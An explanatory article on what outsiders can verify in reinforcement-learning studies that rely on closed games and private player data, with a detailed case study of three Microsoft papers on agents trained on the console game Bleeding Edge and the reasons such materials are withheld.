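# Reproducing reinforcement-learning results that depend on closed environments and private human data

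## What must be shared before others can check a reinforcement-learning result?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from the results of its actions and the rewards it receives. Much of what researchers know about the behaviour of trained agents comes from video games, simulators and similar software. Companies own some of that software and do not let outsiders run it. Some studies also use recordings of human players that only the owner can access. Outsiders cannot fully repeat these experiments. How much they can still check depends on the kind of claim and on what the owner has released.

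### How an agent learns, with Pong as the example

The Atari game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, is simple enough to illustrate all the parts of reinforcement learning. The game program is the *environment*. It takes in an action (paddle up, paddle down or stay) and returns an *observation*, here the next picture on the screen, and a *reward* of +1 when the agent wins a point or −1 when it loses one. The *policy* is the trained function that picks the next action from what the agent has observed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop that the standard algorithms share, in which the agent observes, acts, receives the next state and a reward, and uses that experience to adjust its policy. One game from first serve to last point is a *rollout*, or run, and the record of its observations, actions and rewards is a *trace*.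 The program also keeps *game internals*, which are numbers that a single picture does not show, such as the speed of the ball.

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways that agents can learn from people as well as from rewards. In *imitation learning*, people play a game such as Pong while software records each screen and the move they made on it, and the policy is then trained to fit those pairs. The basic version, which treats the task as ordinary prediction, is called behavioural cloning. In learning from preferences, a person watches two clips of play, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict those choices and then scores runs that no person has watched. The number of human judgements can be as small as 1% of the number of actions the agent takes. Both methods produce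 human data that, like the game itself, may be private.

### Why a dataset cannot stand in for the game

To check an image classifier, other researchers need the classifier and a file of labelled test images. Running the classifier on those images reproduces the published accuracy, or very nearly. Pong has no such file because the screens an agent sees depend on its earlier moves, so different policies lead to different screens.

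Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole run $\tau$ as a product. With $P$ for the policy, it is

$$p(\tau)=d(s_0)\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the game at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The game starts in a state chosen by the rule $d$ and moves from one state to the next by the rule $T$. The score in a paper is an estimate of the average total reward over runs drawn from this distribution. $P$ comes with the agent, while $d$ and $T$ come with the game. Someone who has only the agent can compute what it would do on any given screen, but not which screen would come next, so they cannot recompute the score.

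*Off-policy evaluation* partly gets around this by estimating one policy's score from logs of another's play. The textbook version weights each logged run in proportion to $\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_t)/B(a_t\mid s_t)$, where $B$ is the policy that produced the logs. The factors $d$ and $T$ cancel, so the weighted average is correct in expectation without access to the game, provided $B$ has some chance of making every move that $P$ might make. But the logs may contain few runs that match $P$'s play. Suppose $P$ always makes one particular move in each state and $B$ makes the same move 90% of the time. The chance that a logged run agrees with $P$ for 100 steps is $0.9^{100}$, about 1 in 38,000, and a game of Pong lasts much longer than that.

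*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) reviews theory that supports the same conclusion. Estimation gets harder as a policy departs further from the logs, and the guarantees rest on very strong assumptions. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) report in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that most methods don't guarantee accuracy. Their own method gives an interval instead of a single figure. When the logs come from people, the checker also has to estimate $B$, because nobody knows it.

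To check how well an imitation-learning policy plays, others need access to the game as well as the human recordings. The recordings are a fixed file, so a checker can use them to measure how often the policy predicts the human move. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, explains why a policy that scores well on this measure can still play badly. A small mistake can take it to a position the human players never reached, where its training data offers little guidance and it errs again. If it errs at rate $\varepsilon$ on the screens in the human recordings, the best general bound on its expected mistakes over a run of $n$ steps grows as $n^2\varepsilon$. Training on the screens that the policy itself reaches, with an expert to label them, reduces this to $n\varepsilon$. At an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the first expression gives 100 mistakes, or one on every step,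 and the second gives one. These are worst cases and a real policy may do far better, but a checker has to run it in the game to find out.

Sun also notes that this obstacle disappears when a language model writes an answer, because the model's next state is the text so far plus one more token (a word or piece of a word). Everyone who has the model therefore also has the environment, though they may lack the reward model and the human preferences it was trained on. The obstacle returns when the model works through a browser or a code repository, because the replies then come from other software.

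### Reproduction and replication

Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. Here, *reproduction* means obtaining the reported result again with the original materials, and *replication* means testing the same claim with independently made materials. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar distinction and explicitly includes the environment. A different team can reproduce a result if it has the same code, data and environment, but can only replicate it if any of these is missing.

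Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveys the competing definitions and chooses not to distinguish "reproducibility" from "replicability". He counts an experiment as reproduced when independent investigators, following the documentation that the first team shared, reach the same conclusion. He defines three degrees of reproducibility. An experiment is *outcome reproducible* if the new team gets the same raw output, such as the same Pong games, move for move. It is *analysis reproducible* if the games differ but the same analysis leads to the same interpretation, for example because the new agent's average score again beats its rival's. It is *interpretation reproducible* if the games and the analysis both differ but the conclusion still holds. Others cannot check the first degree when the owner keeps the outcome private, because they have nothing to compare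 their own output with.

Gundersen also sorts checks by what the original team shared: text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all three (R4). Sharing more makes a check easier, but a successful check is more informative when less was shared, because a conclusion that survives new code and new data does not depend on quirks of the originals. This is a reason to worry less about closed materials, but only when the replication succeeds. When it fails, nobody without the originals can tell whether the first claim was wrong or the second team ran a different experiment.

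The scheme also has categories for text, code and data but none for the reinforcement-learning environment. The environment is software, though often not written by the researchers, and it serves the purpose that a dataset serves elsewhere. A team could publish its training code and its logs, satisfy the code and data categories, and still leave outsiders unable to run a single game. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) adopts Gundersen's definition and estimates from documentation that 64% of empirical papers in 2024 were reproducible. It tracks seven kinds of documentation and does not list the environment separately, although "software dependencies" comes near it.

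### Four things a checker may need

The following notation is not standard in the literature. Let $P$ be the trained policy, $E$ the environment, $H$ the human data, and $f$ the measured features of a run. Then $f(P,E)$ is the distribution of those features over many runs of $P$ in $E$, and $f(H)$ is their distribution over the human recordings.

A *score claim* has the form "the average reward of $P$ in $E$ is at least $c$". Checking it takes $P$ and $E$, and the only feature involved is the reward, which $E$ supplies. An *alignment claim* has the form

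$$D\big(f(P,E),\,f(H)\big)\le\delta$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two spreads and $\delta$ is the largest difference that the authors are ready to call small. In words: on the chosen features, the agent's runs look like people's. If the claim is that an agent does what its designers intended, $H$ may be a set of human judgements in place of recorded play.

Two imaginary Pong agents both win 21–5, but one rests its paddle while the ball flies away and the other jitters up and down throughout. If $f$ is the share of time the paddle is moving, it might be 30% for the people in $H$, 35% for the first agent and 95% for the second. Only the first agent plays like those people, even though both agents have the same score.

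*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that policies with similar average reward may still behave differently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) describe a simulated swimming creature that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Three of the four standard training algorithms they tested averaged less than that on the task, so a respectable score doesn't show that the creature has learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing the learned policy in action alongside its returns.

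| Withheld | What an outsider can still do | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ | Train a new policy in $E$ and compare its runs with $H$ | New tests of the original agent |
| $E$ | Query $P$ on saved screens; recompute $f$ from full traces, if the owner released any | New runs, changed situations, replay of minimal traces |
| $H$ | Run $P$ and measure $f$ on the agent's side | The comparison with people, and any check on whose play the owner recorded |
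| $f$ | Run $P$, watch it, and measure something else | Recomputing the reported similarity |

Traces make up for some of these losses. With full traces, an outsider can recompute $f$ on the runs the owner chose to release, which checks the arithmetic but gives little evidence of how the agent would behave in a new run. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) draws the same distinction between replaying a recorded output and generating a new one. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss (2022), in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, use the term *minimal trace* for one that contains only the starting configuration and the actions. If the environment is deterministic, it can regenerate the rest of the run from these, but an outsider without $E$ cannot do so.

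The four items also tend to be unavailable together. A feature such as "retreats when low on health" has to read the health value from the game's internal state, so an owner who withholds $E$ often withholds $f$ as well. Human recordings stored as replay files cannot be read without the game. An alignment claim usually needs all four items, and withholding $E$ alone can leave a checker without two or three of them. Studies of agents trained on the closed console game *Bleeding Edge* make such claims.

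Score claims can pick up a dependence on $H$ too. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, follow the usual convention for Atari games and call an agent superhuman when

$$\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}>1$$

where each term is an average reward. They take the human figure from an earlier study. One number per game stands in for all of $H$, and a reader who doubts that number needs the original human sessions to test it.

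What has been shared determines how closely a check can match the original in Gundersen's terms, which are outcome, analysis and interpretation. A checker with all four items and the random seeds can aim for the same outcome if $E$ is deterministic. A checker who has to retrain $P$ can hope for the same analysis. Rebuilding $E$ or recruiting new players is replication, and usually only the interpretation can match.

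### How much results vary when nothing is withheld

Results in this field vary even when every part is public, so a failed check does not show that the original researchers erred or hid something. In the best-known demonstration, Henderson and colleagues used a standard algorithm called TRPO to train an agent ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runs differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. When the researchers averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves differed so much that a statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 0.0016, even though the groups differed only by chance.

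They also ran three public TRPO codebases with the same settings. Final returns were about 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah and, in the same order, about 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on a second task, a one-legged hopper. The codebase that came last on HalfCheetah came narrowly first on the hopper.

Later work supports this. *GzDRL* (2026) used a deterministic simulator and varied only the seed. Five training runs with the same seed coincided, while five with different seeds spread widely. Results are harder to reproduce on physical robots. Lynnerup and colleagues ran one configuration ten times on a robot arm with the same seed. The first seven runs agreed, but the last three diverged for reasons they never established. Ten runs in the manufacturer's simulator produced similar curves. They also re-ran ten configurations from an earlier study, ten times each. The best published average return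 was 176.62, but they got 137.08 with the same configuration. They concluded that a single reported run is not representative, but did not dismiss the earlier work as irreproducible.

Hundal and colleagues compared five public implementations of PPO, another common algorithm, on 56 Atari games. Three of them reached superhuman scores in 50% of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. When they repeated an earlier study's experiments with a different implementation of the same algorithm, two of the three conclusions they tested were reversed.

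One of their explanations is important for closed environments. The three strong implementations disagreed significantly on nine games, partly because one environment library allowed longer episodes by default than the other. On Atlantis, the longer limit raised one implementation's average reward to about 2.09 million. With the limits matched, its average fell to about 848,000, close to the other two at 881,000 and 946,000. Matching the limits removed the significant differences in three of the nine games, but those in the other six remained unexplained.

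An outside rebuild that scores half as well as a closed original is weak evidence against the original result, because a change of codebase alone can produce a gap of that size. If the environment is open, anyone can run more seeds, measure the spread of scores and look for the setting that caused the gap, as Hundal and colleagues did by reading source code. Outsiders studying a closed environment have only the spread that the owner reports, and they would have no way to find a default like the one that inflated the Atlantis scores.

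## What can outsiders verify in a study of agents trained on a closed console game?

*Bleeding Edge*, an online combat game by Ninja Theory, came out for the Xbox One in 2020. Two teams of four fight over a map, and each player picks one of thirteen characters. Researchers at Microsoft had access to the game and to recordings of human play, and in 2024 they published two papers on agents trained on those recordings. One team asked whether its agent played like people, and the other tried to make an agent do what a game designer wants. Both papers make alignment claims, so checking them fully requires the policy $P$, the environment $E$, the human data $H$ and the behavioural features $f$.

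A retail copy of the game does not provide $E$, because the experiments needed a version that let a program load a moment from an old match, send controller actions, and read every character's position and health. The researchers did not release such a version with either paper. The recordings also depend on the game. The game's servers saved each match as a replay file containing the internal game state and every player's controller actions, and the game has to turn that file into images before an agent can learn from it.

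### Comparing an agent with people

Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, trained a network of about 222 million parameters by behavioural cloning. The network predicts the human player's choice of buttons and joystick positions from a sequence of 128 screens. The training data came from 57,661 recordings, or about 7,900 hours of play. Sharma and colleagues call the agent a proof of concept and are mainly interested in the method of comparison.

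Sharma and colleagues compare behaviour using *task-sets*, which are rules about what a player could do in a situation and whether the player did it. Comparing button presses would not reveal much, because two players can run away from the same fight by different routes. Each task-set has an *affordance condition*, which marks when the option is open, and a *completion condition*, which marks when the player has taken it. In the "fight" and "flight" pair, both options are open when the player's character is moving towards the nearest enemy, and that enemy is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half its health left. The player completes "fight" by dealing damage, and "flight" by moving away while the enemy is still within 3,500 units.

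For each pair the researchers find every time step at which both options were open and ask what happened $x$ steps later. The result for each option is a curve:

$$C(x)=\frac{\text{completions } x \text{ steps after both options opened}}{\text{time steps at which both options were open}}$$

Suppose a player could either fight or flee at ten moments in a match. If the player was dealing damage three steps later in two of those cases and moving away in six, the fight curve is 0.2 and the flight curve is 0.6 at $x=3$. Sharma and colleagues measure the area under each curve, its peak and the position of the peak, along with the fight-to-flight ratio for each of these three measures. This gives nine features for each fight-or-flight pair and 36 for all four pairs. A program called UMAP then places players on a flat map so that those with similar features are close together.

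On this map, people who played the character Daemon spread out according to how much they fought or fled. Nearly all the agent's runs looked alike, with very little fighting. However, the definitions make a fight harder to register than a flight, because a fight requires a blow that lands, while turning round is enough to complete a flight. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found that all the human players leaned towards flight in absolute terms.

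The clearest numbers concern company. Sharma and colleagues measured how much of the time a player was alone and how much was spent near teammates:

| Character | Agent alone | People alone | Agent runs | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon | 73.7% | 44.3% | 116 | 2,059 |
| ZeroCool | 70.0% | 31.2% | 210 | 1,340 |
| Makutu | 70.4% | 34.6% | 208 | 871 |

People playing six other characters were alone between 31% and 39% of the time. Sharma and colleagues take the differences in being alone, fighting and exploring as evidence that the agent is not aligned with humans. This result reflects poorly on their own agent, so there is little reason to suspect they picked flattering numbers.

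An appendix describes most of $f$ in words, including the distances and health levels behind each task-set. The researchers wrote every task-set as a Python routine, but they do not name a code repository in the paper, and some details are unclear without the code. For example, a credited kill counts as a completed fight in the main text, but the appendix mentions only damage. The appendix also defines the solo and group options as open when no teammate is within 3,500 units. Taken literally, this means that counting starts only when a player is already alone, but the results tables describe simple shares of playing time. Readers without the game also cannot tell how far 2,100 units is on the screen.

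### Teammates who do not respond

The human percentages come from full matches among live players, while the agent's come from one-minute runs. For each run, Sharma and colleagues loaded a random moment from a recorded match and let the agent take over one character. The other seven characters kept repeating the last action their human players had taken, such as walking forward. They lost health when the agent hit them but did not react to anything it did. These details are in an appendix to the paper.

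This could affect how much time the agent spends alone. In a live match, a player who has drifted away from the team can walk back to a teammate, or a teammate can come to the player. In the agent's runs, a teammate comes over only by accident, so an agent with exactly the habits of a human player might spend more time alone than that human did. This is a hypothesis, and the agent could instead spend less time alone. A teammate stuck attacking on the spot is easy to stay close to, so a run that begins in a crowd may remain in one.

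A rough calculation shows how much unresponsive teammates could increase the time a player spends alone. Suppose a player becomes separated from teammates at rate $a$ and reunites with them at rate $b$. The long-run share of time alone is then $a/(a+b)$. People playing Daemon were alone 44% of the time, so $a/b$ is about 0.79. Suppose also that teammates cause half of all reunions in live play and that unresponsive teammates cause none. Then $b$ halves, and the share of time alone rises to 61%. Under the same assumption, the share rises from 31% to 48% for ZeroCool and from 35% to 51% for Makutu.

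The agent's figures are higher still, at 74%, 70% and 70%. Under these invented assumptions, the unresponsive teammates would explain roughly half the gap between the agent and people. To explain all of it, the rate of reunions would have to fall to between 19% and 28% of its level in live play. That seems like a large drop, but outsiders can't measure the real rate.

The length of the runs may also matter. Teammates start a match near each other, so full matches include an opening period when they are still close together. A one-minute run starting at a random moment will usually miss that period.

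Someone with the recordings could resolve part of the doubt without running the game. Each agent run began at a moment from a real match, so the recording shows what the human player did in the next minute. Measuring those minutes would give a human figure for the same starting points and length of play.

The decisive test requires access to the game. The researchers would load the same moments, surround a human player with the same unresponsive characters, and let that person play for a minute. If people also spent about 70% of their time alone, the difference would have come from the set-up. If they stayed between 31% and 44%, the finding would be much stronger. The runs in the comparison add up to about nine hours of play, so the test would take little effort for whoever holds the game. A more demanding version would put the agent into full matches with live teammates.

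The finding that people vary and agents do not has a separate weakness, because the Daemon map compares differences between people with differences between runs of one trained network. The map covers 123 people, and each human point averages at least three games by one person. Each agent point is a single run, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a different player because the network chooses its actions partly at random. One person's games might cluster just as tightly as the network's runs do. However, the short runs make the agents look more varied, since features measured over a minute are noisy and noise spreads the points out. A researcher with $H$ and $f$ could cut one frequent player's games into one-minute pieces and see how far they scatter.

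The unresponsive characters are less likely to have distorted the results on exploring, because the targets there do not depend on a teammate's reactions in the way that company does. People mostly headed for the objects they had to collect or the place to deliver them, while the agent moved towards and away from these targets about equally often. But aimless wandering would also produce this pattern, so the agent may simply have been bad at the game.

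Outsiders can check a few claims using only the paper. Sharma and colleagues followed 23 people who had played at least three games with each of two characters. They report that most players inclined to flight (9 of 16) kept that style when they changed character, while most of those inclined to fight (4 of 7) switched. Coin tosses would often give splits this uneven, so this finding has little support.

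### Training an agent to take the jumppad a designer prefers

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied a much narrower task. On the Skygarden map, each team starts on a small island. Players take about ten seconds to cross it to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. People use all three, but Jelley and colleagues wanted an agent that would always take the one a designer had chosen.

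Jelley and colleagues used the procedure that companies use to turn a language model into a chatbot. The model first learns from a large body of human data, then from a small selected set, and finally from a reward model. The numbers below come from the June 2024 version. In December 2025 they recast the work as a position paper that argues more generally for training agents this way, with the game experiment as a proof of concept.

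The first agent learned by imitation from 71,940 recordings of individual players, totaling 9,875 hours. It saw only the screen, at ten frames a second, and had about three seconds of memory. The researchers then ran it for 1,000 episodes from random spawn points. It reached a jumppad in 56% of them, most often the middle one. An agent pressing buttons at random never reached one.

Jelley and colleagues suspect that the test differed too much from the training data. The agent had learned from all thirteen characters, but the test used only one. The agent also began each test with an empty memory, whereas the recordings included an opening animation and earlier play. Someone with the game and the agent could easily test either explanation by changing the character or filling the memory first, then running another 1,000 episodes. At ten seconds an episode, this would take under three hours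 of play. Outsiders can't run these tests, so they have to treat the explanations as plausible guesses.

The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on 300 selected runs, 100 for each jumppad, all with the character used in the test. It now reached a jumppad in 89% of episodes and used the three more evenly. A network trained only on those 300 runs, without the large dataset, failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often. The large dataset also seemed to teach the agent to recover from mistakes. If the agent missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind, it could turn round, while the other network kept walking into the wall.

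**The reward model.** To express what the designer wanted, Jelley and colleagues wrote a rule in place of asking people. A run that reached the chosen jumppad beat one that reached another, which in turn beat a run that reached none. Within each group, the shorter run won. They applied the rule to pairs drawn from 1,000 runs, which gives up to 499,500 comparisons, and trained a reward model $r$ on the results. In the standard formula they used, the probability that the designer prefers run $A$ to run $B$ is

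$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

so a reward difference of 2 corresponds to a preference of about 88%. With only about 100 comparisons, the reward models built on the agent's own network already ordered more than 90% of new pairs correctly.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the agent played 9,600 episodes over about a day. The training algorithm adjusted the agent to favor runs that the reward model scored highly. This worked well for the left jumppad, but for the right one the agent succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training.

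The task looks equally difficult on either side, so Jelley and colleagues plotted where the fine-tuned agent's runs had started. Runs that reached the left jumppad had started fairly evenly from all four spawn points. Of the runs that reached the right jumppad, only 1% had started on the right-hand side, and 84% had started from a single point at the bottom left. In half of its episodes, the agent started from places where it almost never took the route to the right jumppad, so reinforcement learning had almost no successful runs to reinforce. As a test, the researchers used the same reward models to train the first agent, whose routes were more varied. Results for the two sides were more even, although learning was slower and the final success rate was lower.

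They solved the problem by training the agent to imitate the 20% of the 1,000 runs that the reward model had scored highest before starting reinforcement learning. With the same training time, the agent then reached either jumppad on demand in nearly 100% of episodes.

The jumppad task also shows how a reward model can learn the wrong preference. Some reward models used a random compression of the screen image instead of the agent's network to interpret it. For the right jumppad, their accuracy fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew, which is much worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left spawn point. The researchers could spot this pattern because they had the character's position in every run. Someone who saw only the success rates would have known that training for the right jumppad was slower,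 but not why.

### The missing materials matter more than the sample size

A thousand episodes is enough to measure a success rate quite accurately. The usual 95% margin on 56% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times0.44}{1000}}\approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin on 89%, if that also rests on 1,000 episodes, is about 2 points. Chance variation between episodes cannot explain an improvement of 33 points, and ten times as many episodes would not make the result any easier for others to check.

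This margin applies to one trained agent in one version of the game. It does not cover retraining from a different random seed, the choice of character or the empty memory at the start, all of which an independent team would want to vary.

In one respect the jumppad study is easier to check than the study of human-like play. A rule produced the preferences, so the designer's wishes fit into two sentences and anyone can apply them. The main result is close to a score claim, so anyone with $P$ and $E$ could test it without human recordings. They would need the recordings to retrain the agent from scratch, or to check the claim that the first agent chose jumppads in similar proportions to people. Using a rule leaves a practical question open, because a real designer's judgements would be less consistent. Jelley and colleagues list this among their limitations.

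Outsiders have neither $P$ nor $E$. The paper has no link to training code or weights, and the project's website, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, has videos, charts and maps of the agent's routes, but no training code, weights or recordings. The videos show that an agent made these runs, but the researchers chose which to post, and they warn beside the first agent's videos that these are not typical. Code for either of the 2024 papers may exist elsewhere, but the papers and the website don't point to any.

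Another team could still try the same stages in an open game. Success would be a replication and support the general procedure, but it would not test the 56% and 89% figures or the problem with the right-hand jumppad, which may depend on the layout of one island.

### What Microsoft released in 2025

A third paper on the same game, *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), came with much more material. It presents WHAM, which Microsoft also calls Muse, a model that generates game pictures and controller actions together. Given a second of play, it can generate a continuation that looks like *Bleeding Edge*. The largest version has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on about 500,000 recordings of individual players, totalling more than seven years of play.

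According to the paper's data statement, Ninja Theory owns the full dataset and licenses it to the researchers for research only. The statement also cites an impact assessment that raised concerns about publishing data from a game that was still on sale and might still have active players. The players had accepted a licence agreement that covered the recording, and a separate agreement with the studio governed the researchers' use of the data. Kanervisto and colleagues instead released 1,024 sequences of 100 steps each, with the picture and controller action at every step. At ten steps a second, the sample lasts about 2.8 hours, roughly 1/20,000 of the largest model's training data.

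The code statement lists the weights of two models, the 1.6-billion-parameter model and a smaller one with 200 million parameters, and a compiled demonstrator program for prompting the models and editing their pictures. All of these are available under a Microsoft Research licence. The statement does not list the training code or the game.

Outsiders can use these items to repeat some of the paper's measurements. For example, Kanervisto and colleagues tested whether the model's controller actions resemble those of people. They took the 1,024 human sequences and let the model continue from the first ten steps of each. They then compared the two collections of actions using the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much one collection would have to change to match the other. As a reference point, they also measured the distance between two random samples of human actions. The largest model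 came close to that reference during training.

An outsider can recompute this claim, even though it is an alignment claim. The model generates its own images and the feature is the list of buttons and joystick positions, so the check doesn't require the game, health values or map coordinates. The sample of human play is public.

The test is also weak. It compares how often people and the model choose each combination of actions, but not when they choose them. Human actions shuffled into a random order would match people perfectly on this measure and be useless as play. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent stays with its team or flees from a strong enemy. That question is far more informative, but answering it requires information that Microsoft and Ninja Theory have not released.

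Kanervisto and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps an object that a user has added to the picture. The model kept an added power cell (an item that players collect) for a full second in 58% of cases when given one edited picture and in 86% when given five. Outsiders can make their own edits and count how often the model keeps them. The paper's comparisons between model sizes are harder to repeat because the released weights don't include the 894-million-parameter model, which matched human actions slightly better than the 1.6-billion-parameter one.

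The release gives outsiders little help in verifying the two 2024 papers. It does not include their agents, and the sample sequences lack the positions and health values that task-sets require. Outsiders might try to estimate these values from the small images, but the errors could be large and there would be no true values to check them against. A ten-second sequence is also too short to show how much time a player spends alone during a match.

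WHAM could serve as a rough substitute for the game in one test. When Kanervisto and colleagues started it from a spawn point, it generated sequences in which the character went to each of the three jumppads. An outsider could generate a few hundred of these and count the destinations to test whether a model trained on this kind of human play spreads its choices across the jumppads, as Jelley and colleagues' first agent did. But WHAM would be generating the island as well as the player, so the count would mean little if the character walked through a wall or a jumppad moved. Only the real game could show how often that happens.

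The table lists the main claims. "Described" means the paper explains the features but the code is not available. A dash means the check does not need that item.

| Claim | $P$ | $E$ | $H$ | $f$ | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is alone 70–74% of the time (Sharma and colleagues) | Withheld | Withheld | – | Described | Uncheckable |
| People are alone 31–44% of the time (Sharma and colleagues) | – | – | Withheld | Described | Uncheckable |
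| People vary in fighting and fleeing more than agents do (Sharma and colleagues) | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Described | Uncheckable |
| Most flight-inclined players keep their style with a new character (Sharma and colleagues) | – | – | Counts only | Described | Partly: the published counts show weak support |
| The first agent reaches a jumppad in 56% of episodes, and 89% after fine-tuning (Jelley and colleagues) | Withheld | Withheld | – | Simple to rebuild | Uncheckable, apart from the sampling error |
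| Reinforcement learning brings success on the chosen jumppad to nearly 100% (Jelley and colleagues) | Withheld | Withheld | Preference rule published | Simple to rebuild | Uncheckable in this game |
| The same training stages can make an agent follow a designer's choice (Jelley and colleagues) | Train a new one | Use an open game | Collect new data | Choose new features | Partly: by replication elsewhere |
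| The largest model's controller actions resemble people's (Kanervisto and colleagues) | Released | – | Sample released | Described in full | Checkable |
| The largest model matches people slightly less well than a smaller one (Kanervisto and colleagues) | One of two released | – | Sample released | Described in full | Partly: one side of the comparison |

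## Why do companies and researchers withhold games and player data?

If Microsoft and Ninja Theory released *Bleeding Edge* and its recordings, outsiders could check nearly every claim in the two 2024 papers. Some of the companies' reasons for not doing so are good, but a good reason to keep the players' recordings private may not apply to the trained agent, the game or the code that measures behaviour.

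### Ownership and licences

Researchers often don't own the games or data they use. If Kanervisto and colleagues had published all the *Bleeding Edge* recordings, they would have broken Ninja Theory's research-only licence, and other studios would have had less reason to share data in future. Without a restricted licence, there might be no study. Sharma and colleagues write that they could have used several games and chose *Bleeding Edge* because their affiliations gave them access to rich player data that was easy to process.

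This explains why the researchers did not publish the recordings, but not why the owner refused permission. Microsoft has owned Ninja Theory since 2018, so the decision was made within one corporate group, which did allow the release of 1,024 short sequences. The licence is also a weaker reason for withholding the researchers' own work, such as the Python routines that define fighting and fleeing, because those routines contain no recordings of players' matches. The papers don't quote the terms of the researchers' agreement with the studio, which would determine whether they were free to publish the routines.

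### What the players agreed to

When players first logged in to *Bleeding Edge*, they accepted a licence agreement that covered recordings of their games. According to Jelley and colleagues, the recordings let players watch their old games and supported research. The researchers had a data-sharing agreement with the studio and approval from their institution's ethics board. They removed Xbox user IDs when they extracted the data.

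Under this arrangement, a known group of people used the recordings for an approved purpose. If the recordings were released publicly, anyone could use them for anything, and nobody could recall the copies if a player objected. People who clicked "accept" to play a game probably did not expect that.

The studio could ask players for permission to publish, but each match has eight players, and publishing a full replay, with everyone's position, health and actions, would require permission from all of them. If 90% of players agreed, independently of one another, all eight would agree in $0.9^8$, or 43%, of matches. If half agreed, the share would fall to 0.4%, or about 240 of the 60,986 matches in the largest *Bleeding Edge* dataset. Friends who play together might give the same answer, which would raise these figures. The studio could instead publish only the screens and controller actions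 of those who agreed, leaving the others visible as characters.

### Why removing names may not make the data anonymous

Someone can recognise a match from what happens in it. Suppose a player streams a game online with their name on the screen, and a public dataset includes the same game. The map and the eight characters might be enough to find it. If no team has two of the same character, thirteen characters allow 715 different teams of four. With two teams and seven maps, the number of combinations is

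$$715\times715\times7\approx 3.6\text{ million}$$

If every line-up of characters were equally common, the chance that a given match shared its line-up with any other of the 60,986 matches would be less than 2%. Real line-ups repeat more often because players prefer some characters to others, but the score and length of each match would help distinguish those with the same line-up.

The harm depends on whether the dataset links different games by the same person. Sharma and colleagues averaged at least three games for each human player on their map of fighting styles, so they must have known which games belonged to whom. If a public dataset kept that link, anyone who recognised a player in one game could find all of that player's other games. Deleting the link would protect players better, but outsiders could no longer measure how much one person's play varies from game to game.

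Privacy is a strong reason to withhold full matches but a much weaker reason to withhold the two agents, because Microsoft has already released the weights of WHAM, which learned from recordings of the same game. An agent that only outputs controller actions seems less likely to reveal something about a player than a model that can also generate images of the game. Privacy also doesn't explain why the jumppad agent's own runs are unavailable, since the agent was controlling the character. The case is less clear for Sharma and colleagues' agent runs, because each began at a moment from a real match.

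### Bots in live games

An agent that plays from the screen could also be used to cheat. Jelley and colleagues' agent needs only the game's pictures and produces ordinary controller actions, so a skilled user might be able to connect it to a retail copy. Software that looks for programs interfering with the game's memory could miss it. The research version of the game is another risk. It lets a program read every character's position, and studying how it works could help someone write a cheat that shows opponents through walls. Cheating spoils the game for other players, who may then quit.

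None of the three *Bleeding Edge* papers gives cheating as a reason for withholding anything, though Kanervisto and colleagues don't list the concerns that their impact assessment raised.

The agents themselves are not very dangerous as cheats because they play badly. A poor bot could still ruin a match for its three teammates, though, and further training might produce a better one. This risk is mainly a reason to withhold agents and tools that work with the live game. A version of the game that cannot connect to the public servers would be safer, although cheat writers could still study it. Once the servers close, bots can no longer disrupt public matches.

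### The cost of storing and sharing data

The largest *Bleeding Edge* dataset takes up 27.89 TiB (about 30.7 terabytes) and consists of video at 60 frames a second and files of controller actions. Downloading it at one gigabit per second would take almost three days. At an assumed hosting price of 5 cents per gigabyte, each full download would cost the owner about $1,500. A university group that had to pay for hundreds of downloads could reasonably refuse to share the data.

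For Microsoft, this cost is small compared with the cost of the research, and a much smaller version of the data would be enough for many purposes. The largest WHAM model does not train directly on video. A separate network first turns each picture into 540 codes, each chosen from a list of 16,384, and a code of that kind takes 14 bits to store. Kanervisto and colleagues count about 1.4 billion pictures after reducing the video to ten frames a second. The total is therefore

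$$1.4\times10^9\times540\times14\text{ bits}\approx1.3\text{ trillion bytes}$$

which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Users would also need the network that turns the codes back into pictures, and they would lose some visual detail.

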